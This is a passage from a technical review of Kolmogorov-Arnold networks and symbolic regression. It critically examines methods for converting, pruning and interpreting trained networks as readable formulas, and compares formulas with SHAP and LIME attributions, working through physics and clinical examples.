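Several functions often fit the same curve almost equally well. Between −1 and 1, the parabola x² differs from 200·(1 − cos(0.1x)) by less than 0.001, and the straight line x differs from 10·sin(0.1x) by less than 0.002. A trained spline may well have larger errors than these, so the choice of function can depend on the random seed or the number of spline intervals. The test function could then come out as a sum of cosines of sines. Such a formula would be accurate on the data, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it. It would also fail far outside the data. At x = 30, the cosine version of x² gives 398 instead of 900.

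The standard method includes a penalty on complicated functions that can settle such ties. Sovrano and colleagues switched it off in their experiments because it depends on hand-assigned scores and can favour a simple function that is wrong. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect they wanted to study, but for someone who wants an explanation, x² seems a better default than an indistinguishable cosine.

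A physics example from Liu and colleagues shows how much the exported formula depends on the library. They trained KANs to find the boundary between two kinds of electron states in a model material. The true boundary was αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ are settings of the model. With a library of only linear and quadratic functions, the exported formula classified 99.0 percent of cases correctly, compared with 99.2 percent for the true one. It contained four extra terms, which Liu and colleagues dropped as negligible. After rescaling, the remaining terms give 0.93αE + 2λ − 2.41 = 0. This has the right form, but the constant is off by a fifth, so the dropped terms cannot have been entirely negligible.

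For a second material, the true boundary was E + exp(p) − λ·cosh(p) = 0, where p is another setting. Fully automatic conversion with a large library gave a long formula of nested sines, arctangents and exponentials that was right in 97.1 percent of cases. Choosing some functions by hand gave four more formulas, with accuracies from 95.4 to 97.7 percent. None of them was the true formula, which scored only slightly higher, at 98.6 percent, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to which functions were correct.

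The second fault is that the standard conversion ignores how an error on one edge affects later edges. Suppose an edge gives node h the value 0.1, and the next edge computes 1/h. If the first edge's replacement gives 0.11 instead, the output drops from 10 to about 9.1. The fit on the first edge looks excellent because it is off by only 0.01, but the formula's output is off by about 9 percent. The conversion also fits the next edge to the inputs it received in the original network, although the earlier replacement has changed them. Retraining the constants can correct some of these errors, but it cannot replace a badly chosen function.

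### Testing replacements inside the whole network

Sovrano and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which judge a function by its effect on the whole network's error.

Their greedy method starts with the edge that matters most. It replaces the edge's curve with a candidate function, trains the entire network briefly, records the error on held-out data and restores the network. After trying every candidate, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves on to the next edge. With 25 candidates and 100 training steps for each, the eight edges of the test function would need 20,000 steps, compared with 200 for an ordinary stage of training.

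Their gated method makes most of the choice during training. Each edge is a weighted mixture of all the functions in the library from the start:

φ(x) = Σ πk·(ak·gk(bk·x + ck) + dk), where the weights πk are positive and add up to 1.

A penalty pushes the weights towards a single function, and the program repeatedly removes the functions with the lowest weights until each edge has five left. It then keeps the function with the highest weight. In the experiments, a short greedy search over those five functions followed.

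The experiments used ten physics problems with known formulas from SRBench's Feynman collection and a library of 25 functions. Sovrano and colleagues varied the number of ordinary hidden nodes from 5 to 100, the strength of the sparsity penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the number of pruning rounds from one to five. They changed one setting at a time and kept the others at reference values. They also tested FastKAN, which builds its curves from bell-shaped functions instead of splines. The table gives the median test error (mean squared error) over these settings for five of the problems:

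| Problem | Standard | Standard, FastKAN | Greedy | Greedy, FastKAN | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 1.03 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.12 |
| I.13.4 | 69.4 | 9.59 | 0.64 | 1.02 | no valid runs |
| I.9.18 | 0.099 | 0.0011 | 0.00025 | 0.00034 | no valid runs |
| I.34.1 | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.0027 | 0.0021 | 0.060 |
| II.34.29a | 0.00022 | 0.00003 | 0.00067 | 0.00049 | 0.0057 |

The largest improvement was on I.12.1, where the median error fell 99.8 percent, from 9.49 to 0.021. The target is just the product of two inputs, so standard conversion can fail badly even on half of the test function. Most of the gain came from the greedy search, which lowered the error to 0.033 even with ordinary splines.

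One of the two greedy variants had the lowest median on seven of the ten problems. On the other three, the standard conversion did best when combined with FastKAN, so the shape of the curves matters as well as how the user replaces them. The random seed can matter even more. On I.13.4, at the reference settings, the standard conversion's error over three seeds averaged 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210, while the greedy method's averaged 0.74.

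The gated method was much less convincing. At the reference settings, it had no successful runs on two problems and only one on each of two others. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that the pruning removed good functions before the weights had settled, and that a gentler schedule would help. On the six problems where they could compare medians, the gated method did better than the standard conversion on three and worse on three.

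The case for the greedy method is strong, with some reservations. It beat the standard conversion on seven problems, and its advantage was statistically significant on six of them, but the tests rest on about ten distinct settings that share one random seed. The greedy method also gets far more training, which may account for part of its lead, and Sovrano and colleagues say they did not match the computing budgets. They measured prediction error but inspected the formulas only informally, so the results don't show how often the greedy method finds the correct formula.

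They also measured error against the data, not against the original KAN. The greedy method retrains the whole network around each replacement, so the remaining curves can end up different from those the KAN first learned. The exported formula is therefore best treated as a new model. It may predict better than the KAN, but nobody has measured how faithfully the formula explains the KAN.

### Choosing the functions during training

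Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, remove the separate conversion step. Each unit in their network, Symbolic-KAN, has several candidate connections. A candidate computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a mixture of library functions. During training, a falling "temperature" and a penalty on mixtures that spread their weight across several functions concentrate the weight on one function. The program then fixes one function and one connection for each unit, optionally deletes weak units, and refits the constants.

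After that step, the network is a closed-form formula that the user can export exactly. Symbolic-KAN is closer to the Equation Learner than to an ordinary KAN because every unit starts with a weighted sum, but unlike in the Equation Learner, training chooses each unit's function. A single layer of three units could represent the test function, with one unit each for (x1 + x2)²/4, −(x1 − x2)²/4 and x3².

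On the simplest test, y = x², the method kept one linear and one quadratic unit, with a relative error of about 0.00001. On sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4·cos(5x), the relative error was 0.8 percent. The network selected sines, a cosine and 1/(1 + z²), all of which appear in the target. But it combined them differently, adding a cosine and a 1/(1 + z²) term whose inputs were built from sines, so a reader would learn which functions to try but not how the target combines them.

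The larger tests have similar limits. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system, Faroughi and colleagues gave the network the form of the differential equations and left only three constants unknown. The estimates were good, with a damping constant of 0.0099 over the shorter time span, compared with the true value of 0.0100. The network's formula describes the oscillator's path over time, so the experiment did not test whether the method can discover the equations.

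In another test, the network had to solve Laplace's equation, where the true solution was sin(πx)·sinh(πy). The network's error was 0.1 percent, and 18 of the 23 functions it selected were sines, cosines or their hyperbolic counterparts. Faroughi and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds the right family of functions, but the evidence is weak because half of the eight functions in the library belonged to that family. The network also nests its 23 functions in four layers, although the true solution uses only two functions. The resulting formula represents the network exactly but is far too long for a person to follow.

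### A mass formula from four numbers

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, used a KAN to look for a known law of particle physics. Baryons are particles made of three quarks, such as the proton. Physicists sort them into families of eight and ten and label the members by two numbers, isospin I and hypercharge Y. The Gell-Mann–Okubo formula, from the 1960s, gives their masses as

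M = a·Y + b·[I(I + 1) − Y²/4] + c.

For the family of eight, the data consisted of four average masses, each copied 1,000 times to stabilise the training. After repeated training and pruning, the KAN gave

M = 355.79·(0.39 − I)² + 142.62·(1 − 0.66Y)² + 918.77,

in MeV, the usual unit of mass in particle physics. He and colleagues multiplied this out and rearranged it by hand towards the known form. They used the fact that Y² = 4I − 4I² for all members of this family, a relation that they had extracted with another KAN. The result was

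M = −188.26·Y + 39.14·I(I + 1) − 17.03·Y² + 1115.50.

He and colleagues call this equivalent to the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula and add that the expressions from a KAN are not unique. But the original formula requires the coefficient of Y² to be −1/4 of the coefficient of I(I + 1), and here the ratio is about −0.44. With the ratio fixed, the formula has three adjustable constants for four masses, so it could fail to fit them. The KAN's version has four constants, so it could have fitted any four masses. The KAN found suitable terms, but people who knew what to look for supplied the physical content of the law.

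The family of ten provides a better test, because He and colleagues held back one mass, that of the omega baryon. They trained the network on the other three, with random noise to imitate measurement errors, and adjusted it to suit the straight line they expected. The exported formula, M = 1383.39 − 147.62·Y, predicts 1,678.63 MeV for the omega baryon, which is within 0.4 percent of the measured 1,672 MeV. An ordinary least-squares line through the three training masses gives 1,684 MeV, which is nearly as close.

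## Pruning inputs, connections and terms

A trained network usually has more connections than its task needs, and each one left in place adds a term to the exported formula. Users therefore have to prune the network before reading the formula. For example, a KAN with five hidden nodes that learns the test function f = x1·x2 + x3² has 15 connections into the hidden nodes and five out of them. If a user converts all 20 to the form a·g(bx + c) + d, the formula contains 20 named functions and 80 constants, and five of the functions each enclose a sum of three others. Eight connections would be enough, but the other 12 rarely become exactly zero during training. Their functions keep small ripples, and the conversion fits a named function to each ripple.

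### Penalties, a threshold and refitting

A KAN has curves where the Equation Learner has weights, so Liu and colleagues penalize the average magnitude of each curve over the N training samples:

|φ| = (1/N)·Σ |φ(x)|.

The magnitude of a layer, |Φ|, is the sum over its connections. A second penalty, the entropy, is low when a few connections account for most of that sum:

S(Φ) = −Σ (|φ|/|Φ|)·log(|φ|/|Φ|).

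Training then minimizes

prediction error + λ·(μ1·Σ|Φ| + μ2·Σ S(Φ)),

where the sums run over the layers, μ1 and μ2 are usually 1, and λ sets the overall strength.

The test function shows why the L1 penalty alone is not enough. The network can compute x3² through one hidden node, as h = x3 followed by h², or through two nodes, each with h = x3/2 followed by 2h². Both versions are exact and have the same total magnitude in each layer, so the L1 penalty is the same for both. The entropy, summed over the network's two layers, is 2.65 with one node and 3.13 with two, so the entropy penalty favours the shorter formula. Liu and colleagues found many duplicate functions when they left out the entropy penalty.

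After training, the user prunes whole nodes. Each node has an incoming score, the largest magnitude among the connections entering it, and an outgoing score, the largest among those leaving it. By default, a node stays only if both scores are above 0.01. The user then trains the remaining network further. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still describes essentially the same procedure.

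In the example, removing the two spare nodes takes away eight connections and leaves 12. Four of the 12 are unneeded, such as the one from x3 to the node that computes x1 + x2, but node pruning can't remove them because they run between useful nodes. The user has to set them to zero separately.

The result also depends on the random seed and the number of spline intervals. Some seeds left the pruned network larger than necessary, and too few intervals tended to produce several crude curves where one would otherwise have been enough.

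A more basic weakness is that a curve's magnitude does not measure its effect on the network's output. Suppose the network computes x3² as h = x3/100 followed by 10,000·h². The result is exact, but the average magnitude of the first curve is only 0.005, so the threshold removes the node and the formula loses x3². The L1 penalty encourages such arrangements, because shrinking the first curve and rescaling the second to compensate lowers the penalty without changing the output.

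### Tracing importance back from the output

*KAN 2.0* replaces the magnitudes with attribution scores that account for later layers. The output gets a score of 1, and the calculation works backwards with two rules:

- score of a connection = score of the node it enters × (standard deviation of the connection's output / standard deviation of that node's value)
- score of a node = sum of the scores of the connections that leave it

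The factor of 1/100 in the last example now makes no difference, because it changes both standard deviations equally. In (x1² + x2²)² + (x3² + x4²)², all four inputs matter equally. Their attribution scores were equal, but the magnitudes wrongly made x3 and x4 look more important.

The scores extend to the inputs, so a user can prune those too. In one example the target is a sum of 100 terms, x0² + x1²/2 + x2²/4 and so on, and only the first five inputs score clearly higher than the rest. The other 95 contribute about 0.1 percent of the output's variance, so dropping them barely reduces accuracy and makes the network small enough to read.

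*Explainable fault and severity classification for rolling element bearings using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2024) describes the score as capturing a node's global importance. That is too generous for ranking inputs, because the scores depend on how the network happens to arrange its calculation. Here are the input scores for three exact KANs that all compute the test function:

| How the network builds x1·x2 | x1 | x2 | x3 |
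|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| [(x1 + x2)² − x1² − x2²]/2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| One multiplication node | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

x3 is the most important input in the first row and the least important in the other two, even though the function and the data are the same in all three. SHAP would give the three networks identical scores because it uses only their outputs. Attribution scores are good for finding inputs that contribute almost nothing, but small differences between larger scores mean little.

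### Shapley values for hidden nodes

Magnitudes also depend on which data the user runs through the network. The curve x + 1 has an average magnitude of 1/2 if its inputs lie between −1 and 0, and 3/2 if they lie between 0 and 1. A node in the same network could therefore pass the threshold on one sample and fail on another. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with a method called ShapKAN, described in their ICML workshop paper *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*.

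ShapKAN computes Shapley values for the nodes of a hidden layer instead of the inputs. The value of a set of nodes is the network's average output when only those nodes pass on their results. The program calculates the Shapley values exactly for layers with fewer than eight nodes and estimates them from random node orders for wider layers. It prunes one layer at a time, starting nearest the inputs.

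Fan and colleagues tested ShapKAN on four known functions, using KANs with five hidden nodes. They scored the nodes on inputs from −1 to 1 and then on each half of that range. With ShapKAN, the two highest-ranked nodes stayed the same on all three ranges for every function. With the standard scores, they did so for only one function. The researchers then pruned equally many nodes with each method and retrained the networks:

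| Function | Test error, standard | Test error, ShapKAN | Exported formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | 0.00055 | 0.00031 | correct only with ShapKAN |
| exp(J0(20x1) + x2²) | 0.558 | 0.536 | same with both |
| tanh(5(x1⁴ + x2⁴ + x3⁴ − 1)) | 0.129 | 0.109 | right form only with ShapKAN |
| exp(sin(πx1) + x2²) | 0.619 | 0.612 | same with both |

For the product, standard pruning led to −0.01·x2 + 0.01·exp(x1) plus a constant, which contains no product. This is the best evidence for ShapKAN, although each formula comes from a single network. The gains on the second and fourth functions are no larger than the variation between runs. The fourth function needs only one hidden node, so an error of 0.6 suggests that retraining was a bigger problem than the choice of node.

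Part of the apparent instability of the standard scores comes from how Fan and colleagues report them. They describe the scores as percentages, but on the half ranges the standard scores add up to between 132 and 175 percent. They point to one node whose score is 13, 27 or 32 percent, depending on the range. Rescaling the scores on each range to add up to 100 changes these figures to 13, 17 and 20 percent.

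The term "shift-invariant" is also too strong. In a KAN with one hidden layer, the output is the sum of the nodes' contributions, so the order in which nodes are added doesn't matter. By the published definition, a node's Shapley value is then its average contribution, which depends on the data. In the three-node network for the test function, the nodes that compute x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and x3 have 25, 25 and 50 percent of the total when the inputs run from −1 to 1, but 44, 6 and 50 percent when they run from 0 to 1. The average magnitudes of the outgoing curves give the same shares, because none of the three contributions changes sign. A node whose contribution is positive as often as negative could score zero even if it is essential.

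### Removing message components during training

Graph networks that learn force laws need pruning too, because they can spread a force over all the components of a message. Tan and colleagues start with 100 components. At intervals during training, they run 10,240 validation samples through the message function and set the lowest-variance components to zero. They stop pruning 65 percent of the way through training, which gives the network time to adjust.

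These pruned networks recovered force laws as well as the two-component networks did, while an L1 penalty on the messages gave only six of the eight correct forms. Pruning was nearly as accurate as starting from two components. The average error was 0.28 instead of 0.25 for a force that falls with distance, and 23.8 instead of 25.3 for one that falls with the square of distance. For springs, pruning was somewhat worse, with an error of 0.23 instead of 0.16.

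Tan and colleagues say that their method does not require the user to know the system's dimension beforehand, which would be an advantage for unfamiliar systems. But they also write that the method removes components until their number matches the dimension, and they don't explain how the program determines when to stop. A user could watch the validation error and stop when removing another component raises it sharply.

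### Thresholds that adjust themselves

*SymbolNet* (Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues, 2024) gives each weight w its own threshold t, which changes during training, rather than applying a fixed threshold such as 0.01 to all connections. The network resembles the Equation Learner but uses a weight only while |w| is greater than t. A penalty proportional to the average of exp(−t) favors higher thresholds, but raising a threshold enough to remove a useful weight increases the prediction error. Both w and t keep changing after a weight is removed, so the weight can return.

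Inputs and functions have thresholds too. An input disappears when its threshold reaches 1. A function whose threshold reaches 1 becomes simpler: a sine returns its input unchanged, and a product becomes a sum.

The user sets a target α for the share of weights to remove. If s is the share removed so far, the program multiplies the penalty by the current prediction error and by

D = exp(1 − (α/(α − s))^d),

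which starts at 1 and falls to zero at the target. An Equation Learner with 230 weights needs only six for the test function, so the ideal target would be 97 percent. With real data nobody knows the ideal target, and Tsoi and colleagues ran 40 trials with different targets and network sizes.

They set d to 0.01 to keep the network from losing most of its weights before it had learned anything, but their formula seems to do the opposite. With d this small, D is still 0.98 when the network is nine-tenths of the way to the target, so the penalty hardly weakens until the end. Starting the thresholds at zero and allowing weights to return are more likely to protect useful weights.

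Tsoi and colleagues designed SymbolNet for fast electronics at particle colliders, where a short formula can replace a large network. One task was to use 16 measurements to identify which of five kinds of particle had produced a spray of debris. One trained network gave five formulas, one for each kind, with an average of 16 nodes. Together they classified 71 percent of cases correctly. The formulas use only four of the 16 measurements, and the one for the Z boson is 0.43·exp(−6.9·c²), where c is a single measurement. These formulas are the model itself, because the program gets them by writing out the trained network.

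### Gates and symbolic fidelity

All of these methods can leave a small network whose curves still resemble no named function. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, by James Bagrow and Josh Bongard, describes a network called S2KAN that combines pruning with choosing functions. Each connection starts as a sum of candidate terms: named functions such as x, x² and log x, a few sines and cosines, and an ordinary spline. Each term has a gate that can switch it on or off, with one gate for the whole spline. A connection disappears if all its terms are switched off. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) similarly trains gates along with the curves instead of pruning afterwards.

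A gate that is strictly on or off has no gradient, so training could not adjust it. During training, S2KAN draws each gate's value at random between 0 and 1, with a sizeable chance of exactly 0 or 1, and adjusts the probability p that the gate is open. After training, S2KAN keeps each term whose gate has a p above 1/2.

The penalty comes from the idea of minimum description length, which favours the model that needs the fewest bits to record both the model and its errors. For n training samples, S2KAN minimizes

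½·log(mean squared error) + β·k·log(n)/(2n),

where k is the expected number of open terms and β sets the strength of pruning. A spline counts as 15 terms in these experiments because it has 15 adjustable numbers. With 800 samples and β = 1, an ordinary term is worth keeping only if it lowers the mean squared error by more than about 0.8 percent, and a spline only if it lowers it by about 12 percent. For the test function, the ideal result is eight connections with one term each, so k would be 8. The 20 splines of the unpruned KAN would count as 300.

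Bagrow and Bongard also define symbolic fidelity, the share of a network's active connections that a short expression can match within a set tolerance. A connection is active if it supplies more than 1 percent of the variance of the node it enters, apart from a tiny numerical cut-off. Unlike ordinary fidelity, symbolic fidelity measures how well named functions could replace the individual curves.

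Their simplest example is sin(x)/x for x between 1 and 15, learned by a network that multiplies two curves. Both a standard KAN and S2KAN fitted the data accurately. But neither of the KAN's curves matched any single named function, so its symbolic fidelity was 0 percent. S2KAN learned sin(x) and 1/x, so its symbolic fidelity was 100 percent. The KAN's failure is unsurprising because almost any first curve can give a good fit if the second compensates for it, so training for accuracy alone does not favor the readable pair.

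S2KAN had an advantage here because its list of functions included the correct ones. When Bagrow and Bongard removed 1/x from the list, the spline learned a nearly exact copy of it in three of five runs, with a sine on the other connection. The standard KAN did not learn this pair in any of five runs. Having the sine available apparently helped the network learn the missing function.

They then used four real data sets. Each value in the table is a median over 30 networks. The R² values are for test data, and symbolic fidelity here requires a single function to match a curve to within 1 percent of the curve's standard deviation.

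| Data set | R², KAN | R², S2KAN | Parameters, KAN | Parameters, S2KAN | Symbolic fidelity, KAN | Symbolic fidelity, S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.911 | 0.912 | 450 | 104 | 10.5% | 22.4% |
| Concrete strength | 0.915 | 0.894 | 6,720 | 76 | 0% | 77.8% |
| Power plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 375 | 37 | 0% | 35.5% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 0.682 | 450 | 61 | 0% | 19.4% |

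The reduction in size is impressive, but the standard KANs had no sparsity penalty and no pruning, so the table doesn't show that S2KAN prunes better than the older method. The advantage in symbolic fidelity is more convincing because it also held against a version of S2KAN with only gated splines, which is a kind of pruned KAN.

S2KAN's predictions were also more often realistic. Concrete normally gets stronger with age, but the standard KAN predicted a substantial loss of strength for 63.5 percent of recipes, compared with 8.8 percent for S2KAN. The two methods also used different training objectives, so the gates may not be the cause of this difference.

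On the concrete and power plant data sets, every S2KAN network closed all its splines, so a user could write the network out exactly in named functions. Every network for the other two data sets kept at least one spline, so a short formula for those networks would still be an approximation.

Bagrow and Bongard caution that readable parts can combine into an unreadable whole, because symbolic fidelity is measured separately for each curve. A typical one of their networks for predicting concrete strength keeps 61 of 448 curves, with 45 inner functions feeding 16 outer ones. In one network they examined, the most important branch described the effect of age with a linear term in log-age plus two trigonometric terms, although strength does not rise and fall periodically. Over the ages in the data, these terms combine to give a smooth, slowing increase, which is hard to guess from reading them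 one by one.

### What pruning costs

The most obvious drawback of pruning is lower accuracy. On the concrete data, S2KAN's typical error was 5.27 megapascals, compared with 4.90 for the standard KAN. *Physical Analogue Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks based on Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units* (2026) reports a larger drop in accuracy for a KAN built from electronic devices, where an L1 penalty raised the mean squared error from 0.008 to 0.024. But pruning doesn't always reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that a KAN with one hidden node predicted exp(sin(πx) + y²) better than one with five, because the larger network could overfit more easily.

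A network can also lose an important behavior even when its error increases only slightly. Bagrow and Bongard trained networks to predict a chaotic model of three species, in which small differences between starting populations grow over time. At β = 1, S2KAN's error for a single step was only 0.00027, although this was five times the standard KAN's. But when the researchers ran the networks for many steps, small differences typically no longer grew, so the chaos was lost. At β = 0.1, a typical network remained chaotic.

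Pruning can also remove an input that matters when a correlated input can replace it. The concrete data included both age and log-age, and the four leading branches of the network above no longer used age. The formula correctly omits raw age there, but this doesn't mean that age has no effect. Which input survives can depend on the random seed. In an example from *KAN 2.0*, the target was the relativistic mass of a moving object, and the inputs included both its speed as a fraction of the speed of light and the exact correction factor for that speed. With one seed, the network used the correction factor without the speed. With another, it used both, and its loss was 100 times as high.

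If x4 always equals x3 in the data, a pruned network for the test function may yield the formula x1·x2 + x4². This formula fits the data perfectly but fails when x3 and x4 differ. Conditional Shapley values would at least divide the credit between the two inputs, whereas the formula doesn't show that x3 would have fit equally well.

Finally, training can close a path before the network has learned to use it. Products are especially vulnerable, because once one factor is zero, the other gets no useful training signal. In the sin(x)/x experiment without 1/x, raising β to 30 made two of the five networks close both splines, and their R² fell to about 0.31. In most experiments, S2KAN reduces this risk by training without any penalty for the first 200 to 500 passes through the data. The Equation Learner and MorphingNet do much the same.

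Waiting longer doesn't help if the network can't represent the function. Bagrow and Bongard trained ten S2KANs without hidden nodes on 2·sin(x)·cos(y). Such a network can only add a function of x to a function of y. The product averages zero over either input, so the best the network can do is predict a constant. All ten networks closed every gate and explained none of the variance. Their symbolic fidelity was still 100 percent by convention, because they had no active connections left to judge.

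## What a formula answers and what an attribution answers

Two models can make the same prediction and receive the same attribution scores, yet respond differently when an input changes. Their formulas would show the difference, because a formula gives the output for any set of input values. But a formula doesn't rank the inputs by how much each mattered in a particular case, which a rejected loan applicant may want to know.

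### Different functions with the same scores

Here is the test function f beside two other functions, g and h, at the point (1, 1, 0):

| | f = x1·x2 + x3² | g = (x1 + x2)/2 + x3² | h = x1 + x2 − 1 + x3² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2, −1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/3 | 1, 1, −1/3 |
| LIME slopes | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Output after setting x1 to 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
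| Output after setting x1 and x2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The formulas f and g have the same Shapley values, but setting x1 to 0 removes the whole product in f and only half of the sum in g. The formulas f and h have the same LIME slopes and give the same output when only x1 drops to 0, but their outputs differ when x2 drops to 0 as well.

Using both methods would tell these three functions apart, but it wouldn't rule out others. The function

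(x1 + x2)/4 + 3·(x1² + x2²)/8 − 1/4 + x3²

has the same output, Shapley values and LIME slopes as f at (1, 1, 0). If x1 is 0, it gives 3/8 where f gives 0.

This comparison uses SHAP and LIME at only one point, and their results at other points can distinguish the functions. At (1, −1, 0), the Shapley value of x1 is −1/2 for f and 1/2 for g. At (0, 0, 0), the LIME slopes of x1 and x2 are 0 for f and 1 for h. Interaction scores distinguish f from g even at the original point, because the pair x1 and x2 has a score of 1 in f and 0 in g. Someone who can run the network needs neither a formula nor an attribution to answer a single what-if question. Running the network with x1 set to 0 gives the exact output, while a surrogate formula only approximates it.

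Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define in general terms when an explanation is informative. They start with every function the model could be and keep those that match its prediction at the chosen point. They call the explanation informative if keeping only the functions that also have the given explanation lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels.

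Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the reader already knows about the model. If the reader knows the model is linear, its output and gradient at one point determine it completely, but if it may also contain tiny, steep wiggles, that gradient is no longer informative. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable the model is, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around the point.

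This standard is demanding, because Shapley values can correctly describe how one prediction differs from the average even if they hardly narrow down which function the model computes. But the result shows that readers can't work out a complex model's other predictions from one set of scores. An exact formula easily meets the standard because it leaves only one possible function.

### Questions that a formula can answer

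Anyone with the formula for f can answer these questions by hand:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the output at (1, 1, 0)? | 1·1 + 0² = 1 |
| What would it be if x1 were −1? | −1 |
| How fast does the output change with each input? | x2 for x1, x1 for x2, and 2·x3 for x3 |
| How high and low can it go, with inputs from −1 to 1? | 2 and −1 |
| Can raising x1 lower the output? | Yes, whenever x2 is negative |
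| What happens when x3 is very large? | The output grows with the square of x3 |
| What are the Shapley values? | x1·x2/2, x1·x2/2 and x3² − 1/3 |

The last row requires both the formula and the distribution of the inputs. Together they give exact Shapley values at every point, without sampling. Recovering the formula from Shapley values is much harder, as g shows.

A formula also lets readers check units. If x1 and x2 are lengths, x1·x2 is an area, so x3 must be a length too or the sum makes no sense. This check is weaker when the formula contains fitted constants, because a constant can have units of its own. For example, the spring formula from the graph network contains the factor 1 − 1/r, whose units are consistent when r is a length only because the 1 in the numerator is the springs' rest length.

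All of these answers describe the formula. If a network still makes the predictions, some of the answers may be badly wrong for the network even when its outputs closely match the formula's. Suppose the formula is f and the network computes f + 0.01·sin(1000·x1). Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes in x1 can differ by as much as 10. A surrogate with a small error therefore approximates the network's outputs well, but it doesn't reliably show the network's slopes or whether its output always rises with an input. Users can rely on those answers only if they predict with the formula itself.

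### Ranking the reasons for one case

Suppose a lender approves applicants only if f is at least 0.5, and an applicant has x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.3. The score is −0.4 + 0.09 = −0.31, so the lender refuses. The formula shows exactly how the score was calculated, but not which input was the main reason for it.

The Shapley values do give a ranking: −0.24 for x3 and −0.20 each for x1 and x2. The slopes give another, with 0.8 for x1, 0.6 for x3 and −0.5 for x2. A third way is to ask how far each input would have to move, on its own, for the lender to approve:

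- x1 would have to rise from −0.5 to about 0.51.
- x2 would have to fall from 0.8 to −0.82.
- x3 would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.95.

By that measure x3 comes first again, with the smallest change, but x2 is now clearly last. The formula makes all three lists easy to calculate. The right one depends on whether the applicant wants to know how the case differs from the average or what would change the decision. If x3 can't be changed in real life, even the third list is of little use without further information.

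### Additive formulas

Ranking is easier when the formula is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolgomorov-Arnold Networks*, build such a model, called KAAM, by giving each input its own small KAN and adding the results. On a data set about heart disease, with 1,000 people, they obtained

l = U + V + W + 1.4·(male) + 0.82·(stroke) + 0.52·(difficulty walking) + 0.49·(high cholesterol) + 0.21·(smoker) − 4.28,

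where U, V and W depend on age (a), physical health (p) and general health (q):

- U = 1.15·sin(0.79a + 0.6) − 1.09·sin(0.8a − 2.59)
- V = 0.13·cos(1.43p + 3.55)
- W = 1.18·tanh(0.63q + 0.91) + 0.76·tanh(0.7q + 0.86)

The predicted probability of heart disease is 1/(1 + exp(−l)). Age and the two health ratings are in standard deviations from the mean, and the other inputs are 0 or 1. Almodóvar and colleagues discuss two patients, and the formula reproduces both predictions by hand:

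| Part of the formula | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Sex | 0 | 1.40 |
| Smoker | 0 | 0.21 |
| Age | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Physical health | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| General health | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Constant | −4.28 | −4.28 |
| Total | −1.10 | 1.49 |
| Probability | 25% | 82% |

The paper gives 81 percent for patient B. The difference probably comes from rounding in the printed constants. Patient B's total is 2.59 higher, of which 1.40 comes from sex, 0.98 from age and 0.21 from smoking. This breakdown needs no approximation or sampling, because each term depends on a single input.

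Ranking the raw terms still requires a baseline. Adding 1 to the general health term and subtracting 1 from the constant would leave every prediction unchanged but make general health look more important. Subtracting from each term its average over the data removes this ambiguity and gives exactly the interventional Shapley values of l. When Almodóvar and colleagues ran SHAP on their model, it identified the same leading inputs as their own importance measure.

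This agreement with SHAP holds for l but not for the probability. Smoking adds 0.21 to l for everybody, but it would raise patient A's probability from 25.0 to 29.1 percent, and it raises patient B's from 78.3 to 81.6 percent. These figures show how the model's prediction changes with the smoking input, not how much a patient's risk would fall after giving up smoking. Patient B did not have heart disease, despite the high prediction.

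The formula also shows that the contribution of age rises and then falls, which a list of scores for two patients would not show. The two sine terms for age are nearly the same wave, and their sum is close to 2.24·sin(0.795a + 0.576). This sum peaks at about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean age. A patient two standard deviations above the mean would get a total about 0.39 lower than an otherwise identical patient at the peak. A cardiologist might well object to that drop, and could do so without running the model.

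Additive formulas can't represent interactions. The best additive approximation of the test function is x3², which explains only 44 percent of its variance. The restriction to additive formulas mattered much less on the clinical data. KAAM's accuracy on the heart data was 82 percent, compared with 84 percent for a related KAN that allows interactions. On a seven-class obesity problem, KAAM reached 95 percent and the KAN 98 percent. On one of the diabetes data sets KAAM did better, with 55 percent against 51. Most of these differences are within the margin of error.

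An additive formula can also be hard to read. For the same diabetes data, which have 45 inputs and three possible outcomes, Almodóvar and colleagues call the full formula structurally complex and rely on graphs to explain it.

KAAM learns splines and then converts them to named functions, so the heart formula is the model only if the hospital uses it to predict. The conversion seems harmless here, since the splines and the formula both had 83 percent accuracy and found 90 percent of the positive cases.

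### Rudin's case for readable models

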